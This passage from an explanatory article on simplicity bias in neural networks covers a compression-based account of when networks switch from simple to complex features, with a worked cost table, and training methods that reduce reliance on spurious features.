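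The study also helps explain why networks don't always start with broad, blurry features. On artificial images, a network first learned the class with the most distinctive frequencies, even when those were the highest ones. On real images, zebras and hummingbirds were among the classes it learned fastest. The features a network learns early, and those that may later serve as shortcuts, depend on what distinguishes the classes in that dataset.

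### When more data changes the rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will move from a simple feature to a complex one. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The cost of using a rule p on N examples is

total cost = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example caused by its imperfect predictions. A simple rule has a small L, so it needs fewer bits in total when there are few examples. As the number of examples N grows, a more accurate rule can save enough bits on predictions to make up for its larger L.

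The invented example below compares three rules for classifying coloured digits. Some pictures also contain small watermarks that reveal their source, and knowing the source helps to predict the label.

| Rule | L, in bits | D, in bits | Cost for 1,000 pictures | Cost for 20,000 | Cost for 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 10,100 | 250,100 |
| Shape | 2,000 | 0.1 | 2,100 | 4,000 | 52,000 |
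| Shape and watermarks | 10,000 | 0.02 | 10,020 | 10,400 | 20,000 |

The optimal rule uses colour for up to 4,750 pictures, shape from there to 100,000, and watermarks as well beyond that. Watermarks would fail as a guide on pictures from a new source, so more data can first remove a shortcut and later introduce a more complicated one.

To test this, Marty and colleagues built similar pictures and trained networks on datasets of many sizes. They used the number of examples a network needed to learn each rule to estimate how much information it takes to describe that rule. The dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a change of feature correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks changed. The theory predicts a sudden change because it assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, but the networks switched gradually. In real photographs, many features are partly reliable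 and overlap.

The account fits Shah's joined pictures. The digit predicted the label perfectly, so D was zero and no amount of data would favor a more complex rule. The account fits less easily with Shah's unreliable simple feature, which left errors that the complex features could have prevented. With enough data, the networks should have switched to the complex features, but they didn't, even with enough examples to learn those features in isolation. Either the dataset was still too small to cause the switch, or training doesn't always find the rule that the account predicts.

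The theory concerns the number of different training pictures, not the number of epochs. Training a network on the same autumn maples for another 50 epochs adds no green maples to the data. Learning a better feature also doesn't necessarily erase the old one. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu et al., 2023) found that networks retained accidental features even after learning the core features perfectly.

Changing how a network is trained may help when more pictures aren't available. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports that larger updates make networks less dependent on accidental features. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used repeated rounds of training to push networks towards features neglected in earlier rounds. The middle layers of networks from later rounds held substantially more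 information about CIFAR pictures. In simple settings, the method overcame accidental features without anyone naming them in advance.
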